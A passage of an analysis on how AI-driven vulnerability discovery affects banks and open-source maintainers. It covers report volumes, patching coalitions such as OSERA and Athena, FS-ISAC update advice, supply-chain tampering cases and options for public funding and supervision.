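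The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience. VulnCheck reports that they rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and had yet to assess 9. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Garrity compared flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

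Attackers with AI tools similar to those researchers use can probably find the same flaws, so a flaw won't necessarily stay secret until someone patches it. People already find the same flaws independently. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic's report arrived. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, quotes Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, complaining in May that researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so VulnCheck is wrong to treat the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws before Anthropic reports them.

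VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had found and fixed the flaws first.

Neither count includes the repairs that Anthropic's partners make to their own closed products, which seem to go faster. In May Anthropic reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had put over five times the usual number of patches into one release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar contrast at Anthropic itself. The 18,000 issues may include many minor problems, so they aren't directly comparable with the 629 open-source patches. Still, this is awkward for Hugging Face's argument because the one company that a closed program depends on may have paid engineers who can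 change the code the same day.

### Too few people to write the patches

The developers of the encryption library OpenSSL told Poireault in August that they now get about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. If each took two hours to read, that would be 140 hours a month, nearly a full-time job, before anyone writes a patch. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) notes that many projects have no reliable funding for this work.

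Maintainers may also soon have less time to fix flaws. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027. A deadline can push maintainers to fix a neglected flaw, but publishing a flaw that still has no patch would help attackers.

The best answer so far is to send maintainers fewer and better reports. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that checks each finding and attaches reproducible proof. By Cornelißen's own count, the service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Such careful checking may not be possible at fifty times the volume, a limit Anthropic already faces. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 suspected flaws but reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's new free scanner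 is for projects that choose to join.

Companies have also formed coalitions to do some of the maintainers' work. Athena, which Chainguard leads, removes duplicate reports and writes patches. Its members include JPMorgan and BNY (Poireault, 2026, *Chainguard, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*). By the end of June, Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects (SC Media, 2026, *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes*). It is unclear how many of these patches maintainers accepted.

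Akrites, a Linux Foundation project, offers maintainers a shared security team that serves as their single point of contact. It will also take over urgent repairs to critical packages that nobody maintains. Its founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, commits Citi, JPMorganChase, Anthropic, OpenAI and others to judging their success by how many users install a patch, not by how many patches they publish. That is the right measure, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from a published patch and exploit it against users who have not installed the patch.

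### Programs that no community repairs

Open-source volunteers don't repair a bank's private ledger software or a supplier's closed-source product. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because frontier models were finding flaws "they are not equipped to fix".

A bank can use a local model to write patches for its own code, but Carter and Ellison warn that, in tests on more than 37,000 real sets of software components, newer commercial models confidently described outdated or vulnerable software as secure. Banks should therefore give the model current data on versions and known flaws, and stop the process when a check is inconclusive. They still depend on suppliers to patch closed products.

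Old versions of open-source programs are a less obvious gap, because maintainers usually fix only recent versions. A bank may run an old version for years because upgrading would mean rewriting its own programs. The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), a FINOS project, produces patches for old versions, including Spring Boot 2.7 (a common toolkit for Java applications) and Log4j 1.2. Its supporters include Citi, Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, NatWest and RBC.

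The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes a pilot with five banks in which a contractor patched four Java frameworks. Three of the banks confirmed that they could receive the patched versions through their usual systems. This shows that the delivery method works, but not how much sooner the banks closed the flaws. OSERA intends to maintain each old version for only 12 or 24 months, so banks still have to upgrade eventually.

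### Who answers when a free tool fails?

If a free network monitor misses an intruder, the bank can't normally claim damages from the volunteers who wrote it. Carter and Ellison report that bank boards are used to passing liability to suppliers by contract.

A contract with a proprietary software supplier protects a bank less than it may seem to, because suppliers usually limit their liability and the bank's board remains responsible under DORA. Even full compensation wouldn't restart a payment system. The bank most needs support staff who are obliged to respond at any hour, and it can buy that for open-source software too. OSERA plans to hire maintainers under contracts that set service levels. The software then costs money to run, but if one support company does poorly, the bank can hire another and keep the same software. The update duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also help.

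### Banks without the staff

A small bank may have nobody to run free tools. OSERA's ordinary membership costs $15,000 to $90,000 per year or other billing period, depending on the firm's size, though anyone can build the patched versions from public code for free. Even at the lowest fee, a small bank gets far more than it could achieve alone for the same money. But someone still has to test and install each patch, and building software from source takes more skill than downloading it.

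This objection largely holds for tools that a small bank would have to run itself. But the bank's suppliers can use open tools on its behalf. The bank can write this into their contracts, for example by requiring a component list and a deadline for protecting exposed systems.

### Patch today or wait a week?

Banks get conflicting advice on open-source updates. In April, FS-ISAC told financial firms to patch within days, but also to introduce a "controlled delay" before adopting new open-source software. Its updated advisory, *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, shortens the patching target to hours or days and keeps the delay. These instructions conflict because a patch for an open-source component usually arrives as a new version of it.

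FS-ISAC says the delay allows time to find and fix flaws in the new software. Tampering is another good reason to wait, though the advisories don't mention it. In September 2025 attackers tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages into giving up a login, then published versions that redirected cryptocurrency payments. People noticed within hours. The 2024 tampering with XZ Utils, a compression program, was much harder to spot. Someone spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then hid a backdoor in the program. An engineer found it about five weeks after release.

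Waiting a week to install new versions would have protected a bank from the JavaScript packages but not from XZ Utils. The delay also helps only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime.

Suppose, for illustration, that one release in 1,000 contains malicious code, and that people discover four out of five such cases within a week. A bank that waits a week before installing a release then avoids a 0.08% risk of installing malicious code. But if the release fixes a flaw on the bank's public website, and attackers have a 5% chance of using that flaw within the week, waiting adds about 60 times as much risk as it removes. Waiting makes sense when the release only adds features, because it then adds almost no risk.

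A bank can therefore delay ordinary updates and send urgent security fixes through a faster procedure:

1. Shield the affected system at once.
2. Confirm that the new version comes from the real maintainers, and compare the changed code with the announced fix.
3. Build and test it on an isolated machine.
4. Install it on a few servers, block any outgoing connections they don't need, and watch for unusual behaviour before continuing.

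Checking the maintainer's signature wouldn't have been enough with XZ Utils, because the attacker had become a maintainer. Small patches for the version already in use, like those from OSERA, help because engineers have only a few changed lines to check. Using them also means trusting another organisation, which attackers could target.

Such patches are a temporary solution under FS-ISAC's advice. The April advisory let firms run software up to two major versions behind the latest, but the update allows only one. Banks will probably need the faster procedure often. On 23 November, PYMNTS's *Critical Java Vulnerability Raises New Security Concerns for Banks* (2026) reported the second call in a month for banks to search for a critical flaw in widely used software.

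### What public policy could add

Public money would probably do the most good if it went to maintainers. Anyone can use OSERA's patches for free, so each bank is tempted to let others fund them, as happens with open-source maintenance in general.

In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. The grants would pay for about 83 engineers for a year, assuming each costs $150,000. An equal split among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws would give each about $18,000. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* includes a warning that grants alone won't solve the problem.

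Much more money is going into repairs for paying customers. Poireault reports $5 billion of backing for Lightwell, a project by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat that concentrates on the software Red Hat's business customers use. Banks could close some of the gap. If 1,000 banks each paid $15,000 a year, they would raise $15 million, more than all the March grants combined. Supervisors could collect this alongside their existing fees. The fund should pay maintainers for their time, because paying per patch would reward trivial patches.

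Authorities could also support a shared testing service. Suppose 100 banks each spend 10 hours testing the same patch, for a total of 1,000 hours. If a shared laboratory spent 100 hours testing it on the most common systems, and each bank then needed only 3 hours to test its own set-up, the total would fall to 400. Payment system operators could contribute test copies of their systems. The laboratory couldn't reproduce every bank's old programs, and a mistake in its testing could affect all 100 banks, so each bank would still have to install the patch in stages.

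Supervisors could make open tools easier to adopt by stating what evidence they accept. A bank's staff may prefer a well-known commercial product simply because it is easier to defend to an inspector. The Linux Foundation says OSERA aims to produce standard records, matched to the requirements of DORA and other EU laws, that show a bank has tested and installed a patch.

These records shouldn't count as proof by themselves. OSERA lets a provider show that its work follows OSERA's standards, but it doesn't yet certify anyone, because its members haven't agreed who would review the evidence or withdraw a certificate. A supervisor could instead ask for results it can check, such as a complete component list or the share of planted flaws that a scanner found. It could apply the same test to free and commercial tools.

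### A judgement for each stage

Open-source tools probably offset what attackers gain from AI for widely used open-source software. Defenders can search the same code as attackers with similar models, and they have already reported thousands of flaws. It is less clear whether the tools do the same for a bank's private code. The bank has an advantage because it can read that code, but only if it has staff to run the search and check the results.

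Open-source tools don't yet offset what attackers gain from AI when it comes to fixing vulnerabilities. Banks take a median of 69 days to patch, while some attackers now need only a day, and an AI-written patch does little to shorten testing and approval. Shared patches for old software versions could save weeks when a bank would otherwise need a long upgrade. For now, a bank can reduce its exposure more by shielding its public-facing systems and fixing them first, as the hypothetical bank with a growing backlog could.

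Well-staffed banks can probably keep up in detecting familiar kinds of attack. Free monitoring tools record the necessary evidence, and an open-weight model can help staff analyse it quickly, as one did at Hugging Face. But intruders often move on to a second machine within half an hour, so a bank also needs someone on duty or a safe way to isolate a machine automatically. A small bank with neither of these and no outside company to watch its alerts will fall behind, however good its free tools are.

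There is too little evidence to say that open-source tools offset what attackers gain from AI during recovery. Restoring a ledger takes about as long whether a person or an AI agent damaged it, but agents may damage more systems at once. Free backup programs such as Bacula can copy and restore data, but a bank also needs spare machines and staff who have practised restoring many systems in the right order.
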